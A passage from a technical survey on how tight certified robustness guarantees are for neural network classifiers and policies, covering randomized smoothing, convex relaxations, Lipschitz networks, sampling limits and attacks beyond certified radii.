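Real point clouds are much larger than the noise that classifiers can tolerate. In tests on handwritten digits and computer-aided designs, the tight certificate offered no meaningful benefit over the simple one. But accounting for symmetry mattered a great deal. Adding a rotation of 2 degrees to small random perturbations left the ordinary certificate covering almost no inputs, but barely affected the symmetry-aware certificates.

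### The range of valid inputs

An attacker also has to produce a valid image, since a system can reject one with pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. This constraint rules out some attacks rather than some models. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) uses it to derive significantly better ℓ1 certificates without changing the classifier or the noise.

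The gain comes from excluding attacks that push pixels outside their valid range. For independent uniform noise with γ = 2 and p = 0.9, the earlier formula gives an ℓ1 radius of 1.6, and the worst attack changes one pixel by 1.6. On a black image, no pixel can change by more than 1, so the worst valid attack brightens one pixel fully and applies the rest of the change to another. This leaves more overlap between the cubes of noise than the same total change to one pixel, so the radius rises to 1.8. This value is tight because a model constructed in the cube argument attains it.

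Knowing the valid pixel range does not improve ordinary Gaussian ℓ2 certificates, because an attacker can spread a shift of the same length over many pixels without leaving that range.

### A limit on how fast the base model changes

A half-space model jumps from A to B at its boundary. If the base model returns a score between 0 and 1 with a Lipschitz constant L, the score cannot jump and needs a distance of at least 1/L to fall from 1 to 0. The smoothed model then averages scores instead of counting votes. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, use this fact to derive larger radii. (They also propose narrower confidence intervals for the class probabilities.)

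The worst-case score is a ramp that falls steadily over a distance of 1/L. If the ramp starts at s₀ relative to the input, the slope of Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score is

L( Φ((s₀ + 1/L)/σ) − Φ(s₀/σ) ) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where s₀ makes the average score equal p. For a half-space, this slope is 1/σ. Delattre and colleagues divide Φ⁻¹(p) by the largest slope in a neighbourhood of the input. The limit on the slope is tight, since a ramp attains it. Their radius is more cautious than necessary, because the slope becomes smaller as the score approaches one half.

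It is hard to find a valid L small enough to be useful. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound, but for ResNet-110, a standard image network, trained with noise of 0.5, the product is 9.71 × 10⁹. Delattre and colleagues also searched for steep places near the inputs and estimated a local constant of 19. Such a search can miss a steeper place, so it gives only a lower bound on the true constant, while a certificate needs an upper bound. They state that the estimates "cannot be directly used for certification", and offer their adjusted radii as an explanation of why smoothed models resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee.

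The next table shows how much this fact could help. The values are calculated exactly from the ramp for σ = 0.12 and an average score of 0.9, assuming each value of L is a proven limit that holds everywhere. LiResNet is a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant.

| Limit on the slope of the base score | Source of the number | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.154 |
| 9.71 × 10⁹ | ResNet-110, layer product | 0.154 |
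| 19 | ResNet-110, estimate | 0.155 |
| 6 | LiResNet, layer product | 0.166 |
| 4.8 | LiResNet, estimate | 0.172 |

Even proving that ResNet-110 has a Lipschitz constant L of 19 would add less than 1% to its radius, because the ramp would be less than half as wide as σ. So a single Lipschitz constant explains little of that network's extra robustness. For LiResNet, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid upper bound on L, and using it adds about 8% to the radius.

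### Facts about policies

Policy smoothing and ReCePS use only the rewards from noisy episodes. The facts in this section have analogues for policies, but some fail against an adaptive attacker.

The two-step robot is a counterexample to using the slope for a guarantee against adaptive attacks. A small planned change to the second observation helps after a step in one direction as much as it hurts after a step in the other. A small change to the first observation has no effect on the average either, so the slope is zero. For an attack budget of σ, the slab formula would therefore guarantee a success rate of 74%. This holds for planned attacks, the best of which reduces the rate from 90% to 76%, but an adaptive attacker reduces it to 61%.

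Dipole smoothing would give the same false guarantee, because the robot falls under one sequence of noise exactly when it falls under the opposite sequence. The game is also mirror-symmetric and still attains the ordinary bound, so this symmetry alone cannot improve the bound. To use the slope safely, a researcher would have to measure it for the most damaging adaptive attack, and for the robot that slope is as steep as a half-space's.

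A second success rate, measured with Gaussian noise of a different strength, does carry over to adaptive attackers. The worst-case region then depends on the sum S from the derivation for adaptive attackers and on the total squared length of the offsets. Without an attack, the mean of exp(λη·ε − μ‖η‖²) at each step depends on the perturbation ε only through its length. By the earlier running-product argument, S and the total squared length therefore have the same joint distribution for an adaptive attacker as for a single planned shift.

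But this fact would add little in games with images. Over 100 frames of 84 by 84 pixels, the length of the noise varies by only about 0.08% around its mean, so unless the two strengths are almost equal, the length shows which one is in use. A worst-case environment-policy pair could then behave like a half-space at one strength and have any success rate at the other.

A Lipschitz limit would have to cover the environment as well as the policy. Even if the policy's actions change smoothly with its observations, in Pong a tiny difference in the paddle's position can decide whether it hits the ball.

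## How tight are certificates that do not rely on noise?

Smoothing uses only a network's outputs, but a researcher who has the weights can calculate directly what an attack could do. In principle, such a certificate can be exact, because the weights determine the network's output on every input. Any gap comes from approximations in the calculation, which are necessary for all but the smallest networks.

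A network with two neurons illustrates these shortcuts. Its input x is a single number, which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1. The neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x + 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Class A leads class B by h₁ − h₂ + 0.1. This lead is 0.1 for x below −0.5, rises to 1.1 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so the network predicts A for every input the attacker can choose. An exact method would report a minimum lead of 0.1.

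### Interval propagation

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, one layer at a time. In the example, h₁ lies between 0 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. The lowest lead these ranges allow is 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, so the method cannot certify A.

No input produces that lead, because h₁ is 0 only when x is −0.5 or less, and h₂ is 0.5 only when x is 1. The intervals don't capture this correlation between the neurons. In a deeper network, the calculation at each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and loses more correlations, so the error tends to grow with depth. CAROL, the certificate for policies described earlier, can use the same interval calculation.

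### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Linear layers cause no difficulty, and neither does a ReLU whose input cannot change sign. An unstable ReLU, whose input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, has a bent graph. The smallest convex region that contains this graph is a triangle, bounded by

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z and ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

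In the example, the upper line for h₂ is (x + 1)/4. The lead is then at least max(0, x + 0.5) − (x + 1)/4 + 0.1, which has its minimum of −0.025 at x = −0.5. This bound is much closer to the true minimum, but it is still negative, so it does not certify A. The remaining error arises because the triangle includes the value h₂ = 0.125 at that point, where h₂ is really 0.

Finding the minimum over all the triangles is a linear program, which is slow to solve for a large network. Faster methods keep only one lower line for each unstable ReLU and substitute these lines backwards from the output to the input. CROWN, a widely used example, gives the line a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area. Here the slope for h₁ is 1 and the resulting bound is −0.4, no better than intervals. A slope of 0.25 would give −0.025, the same as the full triangle. Newer versions therefore search for good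 slopes.

### A limit on layer-by-layer relaxations

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that many published verifiers are versions of the same calculation, which replaces each activation function with a convex region and then minimises the lead, exactly or approximately. No method of this kind can do better than using the smallest convex region for every neuron and solving every linear program exactly. Salman and colleagues also proved that the same limit applies to methods that use the Lagrangian dual, which bounds a minimum by turning the constraints into penalties.

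To find out how much the limit matters, they calculated the best possible bound directly, with separate linear programs for each neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The next table gives results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, tested on handwritten digits. Robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or that an attacker can make it get wrong. The complete solver had up to an hour per image.

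| How the network was trained | ℓ∞ budget | Robust error, complete solver | Upper bound, best relaxation | Upper bound, faster relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To suit the relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the normally trained network, even the best relaxation failed to certify at least 13% of the images that the complete solver proved safe. The gap was below 3 percentage points for the network trained using the relaxation. In a second experiment, on ten digits, attacks on the first two kinds of network needed perturbations 1.5 to 5 times as large as the relaxations could certify. Weak attacks may explain part of that difference, but the figures in the table do not depend on attacks, because the solver proved the upper end of each range.

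The triangle relaxation is optimal only for a neuron considered alone, so a method can pass the limit by also considering the neuron's inputs or other neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU together with the several inputs that feed into it, and its fast algorithm beats the best possible layer-wise bound. Other methods relax several neurons jointly, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that these methods remain incomplete no matter how much computation they use, unless they also split the input region or rewrite the network as an equivalent one.

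### Closing the gap by splitting

Branch and bound makes a relaxation complete by dividing the problem into cases. In the example, one split at x = −0.5 is enough. If x is at most −0.5, both neurons are zero and the lead is exactly 0.1. If x is at least −0.5, h₁ is exactly x + 0.5, and the narrower range of x lowers the upper line for h₂ to (x + 0.5)/3. The lead is then at least ⅔(x + 0.5) + 0.1, which is never below 0.1. Both cases give the true minimum, so A is certified.

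In general, the method calculates a bound for each case, discards the cases it can prove safe and splits the rest by fixing another unstable neuron as on or off. Once every neuron is fixed, the network is linear and the bound is exact. But 200 unstable neurons have 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰. Good bounds usually let the method discard most of them early. Brau and colleagues report that Katz and colleagues proved complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

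The table shows how much the difficulty depends on training. All three networks have 200 hidden neurons, yet the solver settled every image for the third network within the hour and left the robust error of the second network uncertain by 18 percentage points.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. The 2026 verification competition (described by Ladner and colleagues) included image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The largest network had 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, and the tools had an average of 20 minutes for each of its 18 problems. Tools also score for finding attacks, so a network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that anyone proved it robust. The winner, α,β-CROWN, optimises the slopes of its linear bounds and combines these bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Two researchers created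 the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Even a complete method is exact only up to rounding. Earlier competitions accepted attacks whose inputs exceeded a problem's limits by a tiny tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property that another was judged to have refuted. Under the 2026 rules, the organisers check each attacked input against the original limits. An attack that works only within a small tolerance on the network's output still earns points, but the organisers no longer treat it as refuting another tool's proof.

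### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Since training can make a network easier to certify, many researchers build the certificate into the training objective. One would expect tighter relaxations to work better there too. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared five relaxations on handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. It scores each relaxation's tightness by how much it can certify, over a range of budgets, on the same normally trained network.

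| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals at unstable ReLUs only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals inside, CROWN for the output) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (parallel upper and lower lines) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Intervals are the loosest relaxation but gave the best result, and no tighter relaxation consistently beat them across four datasets. hBox certifies every image that intervals certify, so with perfect training it could not do worse. The problem must therefore be in the search for good weights, not in the tighter bounds themselves.

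Jovanović and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. For a neuron with output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x runs from −1 to 1, CROWN uses a lower line of slope 0 when w is at most 0 and computes a minimum of 1, which is correct. When w is just above 0, CROWN switches to a slope of 1 and the computed minimum drops to about 0, although the true minimum is still 1. Training adjusts weights by following the gradient of the objective, which does not reflect the jump.

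The second cause is that some bounds depend on the weights in a very complicated way. If the first layer's weights move along a line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly, but DeepZ and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials, whose degree could be as high as 60,000 for two ReLU layers of 100 neurons. The training objective can then have many poor local optima where training gets stuck. Intervals have neither this problem nor the first, while each of the other four relaxations has at least one of them.

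If this explanation is right, smoothing the objective should help the tighter relaxations. Balauca, Müller and colleagues tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) by averaging the training loss over random changes to the weights. In one comparison, the averaging raised certified accuracy with DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, from 90.04% to 91.88%. Intervals gave 91.23% with ordinary training and did worse with the averaging. DeepPoly's small advantage over intervals supports the view that optimisation causes the paradox.

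How loose a method is depends on the network. Intervals are nearly useless on a normally trained network but work well on one trained to keep them narrow. Such training lowers ordinary accuracy because it rules out many otherwise good networks.

### What a relaxation can analyse exactly

Training can remove slack only if there is some network that does the task and that the relaxation can analyse well. Intervals are loose even for the obvious network for |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When x is between −1 and 1, they allow values up to 2, twice the true maximum. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, cite a proof that no ReLU network for |x| has exact intervals over every input range. For classification, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for some datasets of only three points on a line,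 no ReLU network allows intervals to certify the classification completely.

Baader and colleagues prove that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable, including |x|, can be written as a network that linear relaxations bound exactly. But no relaxation that treats neurons separately can be exact for the maximum of two inputs x and y, whatever network computes it. For example, a network can compute this maximum as y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs run from 0 to 1, the upper line of the triangle relaxation gives the bound (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, while the true upper limit is 1.

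These results rule out exact analysis, but they do not rule out useful certificates. An earlier theorem shows that every continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by some ReLU network with interval bounds as close to exact as desired. The theorem does not guarantee that the network will be small or that training will find it.

### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Another approach is to design the network so that the simple Lipschitz certificate from the first section, the lead divided by L, works well. The product of the layers' constants is a valid L but often far too large, because the direction that a layer stretches most may be one that the other layers never produce. In the two-neuron example, each layer has a constant of √2, so the product is 2, although the lead never changes faster than 1 per unit. At x = 0, where the lead is 0.6, the product certifies a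 radius of 0.3, while the true constant certifies 0.6.

Designers avoid this loss by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and so give each layer a constant of 1 in every direction. The activation function also matters, because ReLU shrinks many differences by setting negative values to zero. Brau and colleagues describe replacements that preserve length, such as sorting the values within small groups.

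Even the true Lipschitz constant can give a loose radius. For two classes, the certified radius is exact if the lead falls at the maximum rate all the way from the input to the nearest boundary, and too small otherwise. It is exact at every input for a network whose lead equals the distance to the boundary. In the example, the lead stops falling at x = −0.5, so the true radius is infinite even though the best Lipschitz certificate is 0.6. With more than two classes, the usual formula also divides by √2, in case an attack lowers one score while raising another.

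A large lead for the top class over the runner-up does not by itself make a prediction robust. For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network's lead fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports better results than earlier Lipschitz networks on most benchmarks. The network's matrices stay orthogonal during training, and shifts of parts of the image representation replace convolutions. The paper proves that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, a convolution preserves the length of its input only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. With extra training images from a generative model, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. On ImageNet, it was 41.2% at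 0.14 for a version with 2 billion parameters, and 22.4% at 1.0 for another version trained for larger radii.

These certificates need only one run of the network, but they are sound only if the Lipschitz constant is correct. The power method, often used to calculate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so the validity of its constant depends on rounding throughout the process. Standard attention layers, which are central to language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Transformers, which are built from these layers, have not yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

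### Reading the weights or counting votes

The band model from the first section answers B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A elsewhere. A ReLU network can represent it with a lead for B of 0.613 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). At x = 0, intervals certify the answer B up to a distance of 0.31, and the triangle relaxation certifies it up to 0.613, which is the true radius. As the first section showed, smoothing with σ = 1 changes the answer at x = 0 to A and certifies a radius of 0.1, although the smoothed model's true radius is infinite.

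The original network's weights determine its true radius, and the interval bound is loose only because the calculation is crude, so more computation can close the gap. This doesn't work for the smoothed model, because its formula uses only the vote share and already gives the largest radius that the vote share can guarantee.

Smoothing has a tight formula that ignores the network's structure, so any classifier can serve as the base model. On large images, it also currently certifies far more than LipNeXt, whose certificates use every weight in the network. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, the denoising method of Carlini and colleagues certified 52.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the smoothing method also needs a diffusion model and many runs per image, and its certificates are probabilistic.

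## What is lost when the bound is computed from samples?

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is tight for the true vote share p, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. Instead, a certifier runs the base model on a finite number of noisy copies of the input and counts the answers. It then has to use the lowest vote share that is reasonably consistent with the count, which gives a smaller radius than the true share would.

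### The certification procedure

Cohen and colleagues certify an input in four steps:

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer, A, as a guess.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for A.
3. Calculate a lower limit for A's true vote share. The chance that this limit is too high must be at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, return A and the radius for that limit. Otherwise, abstain.

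The second step needs fresh copies because a class that wins a small vote often gets more than its true share of that vote. A wrong guess in the first step does little harm, because a class that is not the true winner has a true share of at most half. The procedure can therefore certify it only if the limit in the third step is too high.

The limit comes from the Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934. It is the lowest share that would still produce a count at least as high as the observed one with probability α. The next table gives the resulting radii in multiples of σ, for α = 0.001:

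| Noisy copies | Radius if A gets 90% of the votes | Radius if A gets every vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 1.23 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 1.26 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.28 | 4.35 |
| No sampling error | 1.28 | Infinite |

When the top answer gets 90% of the vote, estimating the radius from 100,000 copies loses only about 1% of it. The loss is much larger when the vote is unanimous. A model that always answers A has an infinite true radius, but the radius certified from 100,000 copies can never exceed 3.81σ.

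### Why the ceiling rises so slowly

If the true share is p, all n votes go to A with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives a lower limit of α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for 100,000 votes. The remaining 0.007% could all lie on the far side of a flat boundary, as in the worst-case model.

Ten times as many votes reduce that remainder to a tenth. But the Gaussian distribution has thin tails, so the boundary has to move only slightly farther to match the smaller remainder. The ceiling therefore grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of n. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, 5σ takes 24 million and 6σ takes 7 billion. Accepting a higher error rate helps little, since α = 0.01 raises the ceiling for 100,000 votes only to 3.91σ.

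The ceiling explains why certified accuracy falls abruptly to zero at some radius. In the earlier ImageNet results, a fixed noise level of 0.5 certified 34.8% of images at radius 1.5 but none at 2.0, because even 100,000 unanimous votes would have given a radius of only 1.91.

### Getting more from the same votes

The Clopper-Pearson limit is slightly too cautious, as Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. With n votes there are only n + 1 possible counts, and so only n + 1 possible limits. If the true share is above the highest of these, the limit can never be too high, and the permitted error rate goes unused.

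Voráček's version draws a random number W between 0 and 1. For a unanimous vote, it solves W·pⁿ = α instead of pⁿ = α. With 100,000 votes, this raises the ceiling above 3.84σ half the time and above 3.91σ one time in ten. He proves that no other valid limit is tighter. The certifier must draw W only once, because redrawing until the result looks good would invalidate the guarantee.

A certifier can reduce the number of samples by more when it only has to test whether an input is robust at one radius. With σ = 1, a radius of 0.5 requires a vote share of 69%, which 19 unanimous votes are enough to establish. But the certifier cannot recalculate an ordinary confidence limit after every vote and stop at the first favourable one, because each recalculation adds another chance of error.

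A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving limits that hold simultaneously after every vote. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the true share were p. In a fair game, the gambler has at most a 0.1% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 1,000. If that happens, the certifier can rule out p. On CIFAR-10, this method needed an average of 531 copies to settle a radius of 0.5 and 2,130 to settle a radius of 2. An earlier adaptive method needed 1,976 and 4,623.

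### More than two classes

The formula for several classes can certify a winner without a majority, but it also needs an upper limit on every rival's share. Delattre and colleagues warn that allowing an error rate of α/2 for the winner and α/2 for the runner-up is not valid in general, because the same votes may determine which classes are the winner and runner-up. The Bonferroni correction avoids this by dividing α among all the classes. With 1,000 ImageNet classes and α = 0.001, each limit may have at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so the limits have to be much looser.

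Delattre and colleagues reduce this loss by using a first batch of votes to sort the classes into groups. The leader and the runner-up each start in their own group, and all other classes share a third. If the third group has more votes than the runner-up, they take classes out of it and treat them separately. A second batch of votes gives a limit for each group that also holds for every class in it, so they only have to split α among the groups.

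Suppose class A gets 45% of 10,000 votes, the runner-up gets 30%, and σ = 0.5. The certified radius would be 0.100 if these shares were exact. Estimating them from the votes reduces the radius to 0.069 when α is divided among 1,000 classes, and to 0.078 when α is divided among three groups.

A simpler argument, not in the paper, shows that α/2 is enough for each side once a separate batch of votes has fixed the leader. The true runner-up is then one particular class, and its upper limit is too low with probability at most α/2. The highest upper limit among all the rivals is at least as high, so it is safe to use regardless of the number of rivals. In the example, this gives a radius of 0.079.

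### Estimating the reward of a policy

For a policy, each sample is a whole episode, and Kumar and colleagues can estimate the probabilities of all the reward thresholds at once with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. After m episodes, with probability at least 1 − α, every observed share lies within

√( ln(2/α) / (2m) )

of the true probability. For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.0136. The certifier subtracts it from each observed share before applying the policy bound.

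The DKW margin is the same for every threshold, while the Clopper-Pearson margin shrinks as the share approaches 1. If a policy reaches some threshold in all 10,000 episodes, DKW guarantees a probability of 98.64% without an attack, and Clopper-Pearson guarantees 99.97%. This small difference becomes large under attack:

| Attack budget | Guaranteed probability, DKW | Guaranteed probability, Clopper-Pearson |
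|---|---|---|
| σ | 89% | 99% |
| 2σ | 58% | 92% |
| 3σ | 21% | 67% |
| 4σ | 4% | 29% |

If the policy's true success rate is 100%, all of the loss in both columns comes from the limited number of episodes. At budgets of several σ, the certificate may therefore depend more on the number of episodes than on the policy.

Using Clopper-Pearson for many thresholds requires dividing the permitted error among them. Even with the 200 thresholds in Cartpole, it guarantees at least a 99.92% probability of reaching a threshold that the policy reached in every sample. DKW gives a tighter bound for thresholds that the policy reaches about half of the time.

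### Forcing the model to abstain

A certificate describes an ideal smoothed model that predicts from the true vote shares. In use, the model has to take a new vote over noisy copies of each input, usually with far fewer copies than for certification. Cohen and colleagues make it abstain unless the winning class's lead is too large to be likely by chance.

An attacker can exploit this rule to make the model abstain, even within the certified radius. With 100 copies, one rival and α = 0.001, the winner needs at least 67 votes. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64, but in the worst case an attack of size 0.42 lowers A's share to 67%, so the model abstains about half of the time. With 10,000 copies, an attack must be of size 0.62 to make the model abstain that often.

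The certificate still rules out a wrong answer, except for the permitted error, but it does not guarantee that the model will answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winning class keeps a chosen lead. On unattacked images, their ImageNet model abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A smoothed policy avoids this problem because it involves no vote.

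### Replacing the votes with an approximation

Most of the computation for a certificate goes into running the network 100,000 times. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, April 2026) proposes running it only once. The method treats the network as approximately linear near the input, so that Gaussian noise in the image becomes Gaussian noise in the class scores. It then approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Each sample from this distribution counts as a vote for its most probable class, and the usual Clopper-Pearson limit and formula convert the votes into a radius.

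The time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from about 124 to 11 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds for one network.

The Clopper-Pearson limit that Lin and colleagues use covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. It does not cover the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes, although they state that their method preserves the formal guarantee. They bound the error of the Dirichlet step only when the scores vary little, and that bound includes an unspecified constant. They do not bound the error of treating the network as linear. That approximation assumes small noise, yet noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28.

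Their results suggest that the error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling found a certifiable majority for the correct class on only 8.4% of images, while the approximation reported one on 85.4%. With 100,000 copies, sampling error is far too small to explain the difference, so for most of these images the approximation must have certified a majority that the smoothed network does not have. The reported radii are estimates and do not guarantee the smoothed model's robustness.

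### Accepting a limited rate of false approvals

The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues also lack the guarantee for each input, but their average rate of false approvals has a proven limit. In the main version, the proxy approves the answer if the network's score for it on one noisy copy of the input is above a threshold.

Zargarbashi and colleagues set the threshold by running the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. A false approval can occur only on an image that the full certificate rejects, provided that certificate is correct. The threshold therefore has to be high enough that the proxy rarely approves such images.

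An attack can also make approval more likely, so the permitted rate on unattacked images has to be lower than the target. For a target of 5%, σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the Gaussian formula gives a permitted rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or 2.7%. For a radius of 0.75, the permitted rate is 0.08%, and 500 images are too few to establish a rate that low. The main version gives no certificates at that radius, but a version that uses more samples to set the threshold does.

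On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, 56% of images passed the proxy and 70% passed the full certificate. The proxy took 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000, with 50 runs to choose the answer by vote and one to certify it. Users can keep the full certificate's coverage by running it on every image that the proxy rejects, which took an average of 829 runs.

The guarantee is that, on average, the proxy approves an answer that an attack has flipped for at most 5% of all inputs. The share of approvals that are false can be higher. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved 29% of images, so the guarantee would allow about one approval in six to be false, although the measured error was much lower. The share of inputs with a false approval can also exceed 5% within a particular class or for an unlucky calibration set. The guarantee requires the original images to come from the same distribution as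 the calibration images, so it fails if an attacker can choose which images to submit.

### Rounding errors and bad random numbers

A program can also issue false certificates because it does not carry out the procedure the theorem describes. The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of nearby images. But a computer rounds the sum of a pixel value and its noise, which can leave traces of the original value. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, estimate that this almost eliminates the overlap for some pairs of CIFAR-10 images that differ by at most two brightness levels per pixel, so that a noisy copy of one image has only about a 1 in 5 million chance of being a possible noisy copy of the other.

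They constructed a classifier that exploits these traces. Standard smoothing certified it at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image had a successful attack within a distance of 1. Their fix rounds every noisy image to a fixed grid of values before it reaches the network. The program draws each rounded value directly from a table of precisely calculated probabilities instead of adding noise and then rounding. The theorem then applies to the network together with the rounding step.

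For images, the repair adds almost no computing time if the program reuses the same noise for the whole dataset. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. Each certificate remains valid, but errors on different images are no longer independent. Certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points on the ordinary networks that Voráček and Hein tested, so they found no sign that rounding had distorted earlier results.

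The random numbers used for sampling may also be untrustworthy. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) study an attacker who has tampered with the software that generates them. Changing one bit in every 64 made the reported robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the standard randomness tests of NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings. Dahiya and colleagues call for randomness tests better suited to machine learning.

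The rounding repair does not prevent this attack, because it assumes that the random bits are fair. A user who doesn't trust a model's supplier can rerun the repaired procedure with random numbers from a source the supplier doesn't control.

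## How much more robust are real models than their certificates say?

A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's true robust radius and a successful attack gives an upper bound, so researchers attack certified models to measure the gap between the two.

### Attacks just beyond the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues ran such a test on their ImageNet model with σ = 0.25. They attacked images that the model classified correctly, each with a certified radius R. The attack moved each image in small steps that increased the model's error, and pulled it back whenever it went beyond a maximum distance from the original. The attack changed the model's answer for 17% of the images when that distance was 1.5R, and for 53% when it was 2R.

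For at least 53% of the images, then, the true radius is below 2R, so the certificate covers more than half of it. The band model from the first section, by contrast, has an infinite true radius. The remaining 47% may be much more robust than their certificates indicate, or the attack may have missed a perturbation that works. The sampling ceiling from the previous section also limits R to 0.98 at this noise level and the test's 1% error rate.

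There is a good reason to suspect the attack. It maximised the average loss over noisy copies, where the loss on one copy is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A single very confident mistake can dominate this average, although it costs the correct class only one vote. Suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies, and the attacker has to choose between two perturbations:

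| Perturbation | Probability of the correct class on each copy | Votes lost | Average of the losses | Loss of the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 and 0.02 | 1 of 2 | 1.96 | 0.68 |
| Second | 0.40 and 0.40 | 2 of 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Cohen and colleagues' attack would rank the first perturbation higher, although the second does more damage to the vote. Salman and colleagues corrected this by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm, as in the last column. They estimated the gradient from up to 128 noisy copies, and more copies brought no substantial improvement. The success rates of 17% and 53% are lower bounds, because a better attack could only raise them. Higher rates would mean that the certificates are closer to the true radii.

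### Attackers who see only the answers

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, reported a much larger gap. They ran three attacks that use only the model's answers, not its weights or scores, with up to 2,000 queries for each of 200 ImageNet images. The perturbations these attacks found were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii.

This does not contradict the ImageNet test by Cohen and colleagues, because an attacker without the weights has far less information. The noise was also weak, with σ = 0.05 or 0.15 for an ordinary ResNet-50. At σ = 0.05, the certified radius is only 0.19 even if all 100,000 noisy samples get the same label, however robust the model is.

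A large certified radius requires strong noise and many noisy copies of the input, but neither helped much against these attacks. Using fewer copies made the model harder to attack. Raising σ from 0.05 to 0.15 made it only slightly harder to attack and increased the accuracy loss from 3% to 12%. A network trained on noisy images and smoothed with σ = 0.25 was no more robust or accurate than the ordinary network smoothed with σ = 0.15. Against one of the attacks, it was less robust than a ResNet-50 with no smoothing.

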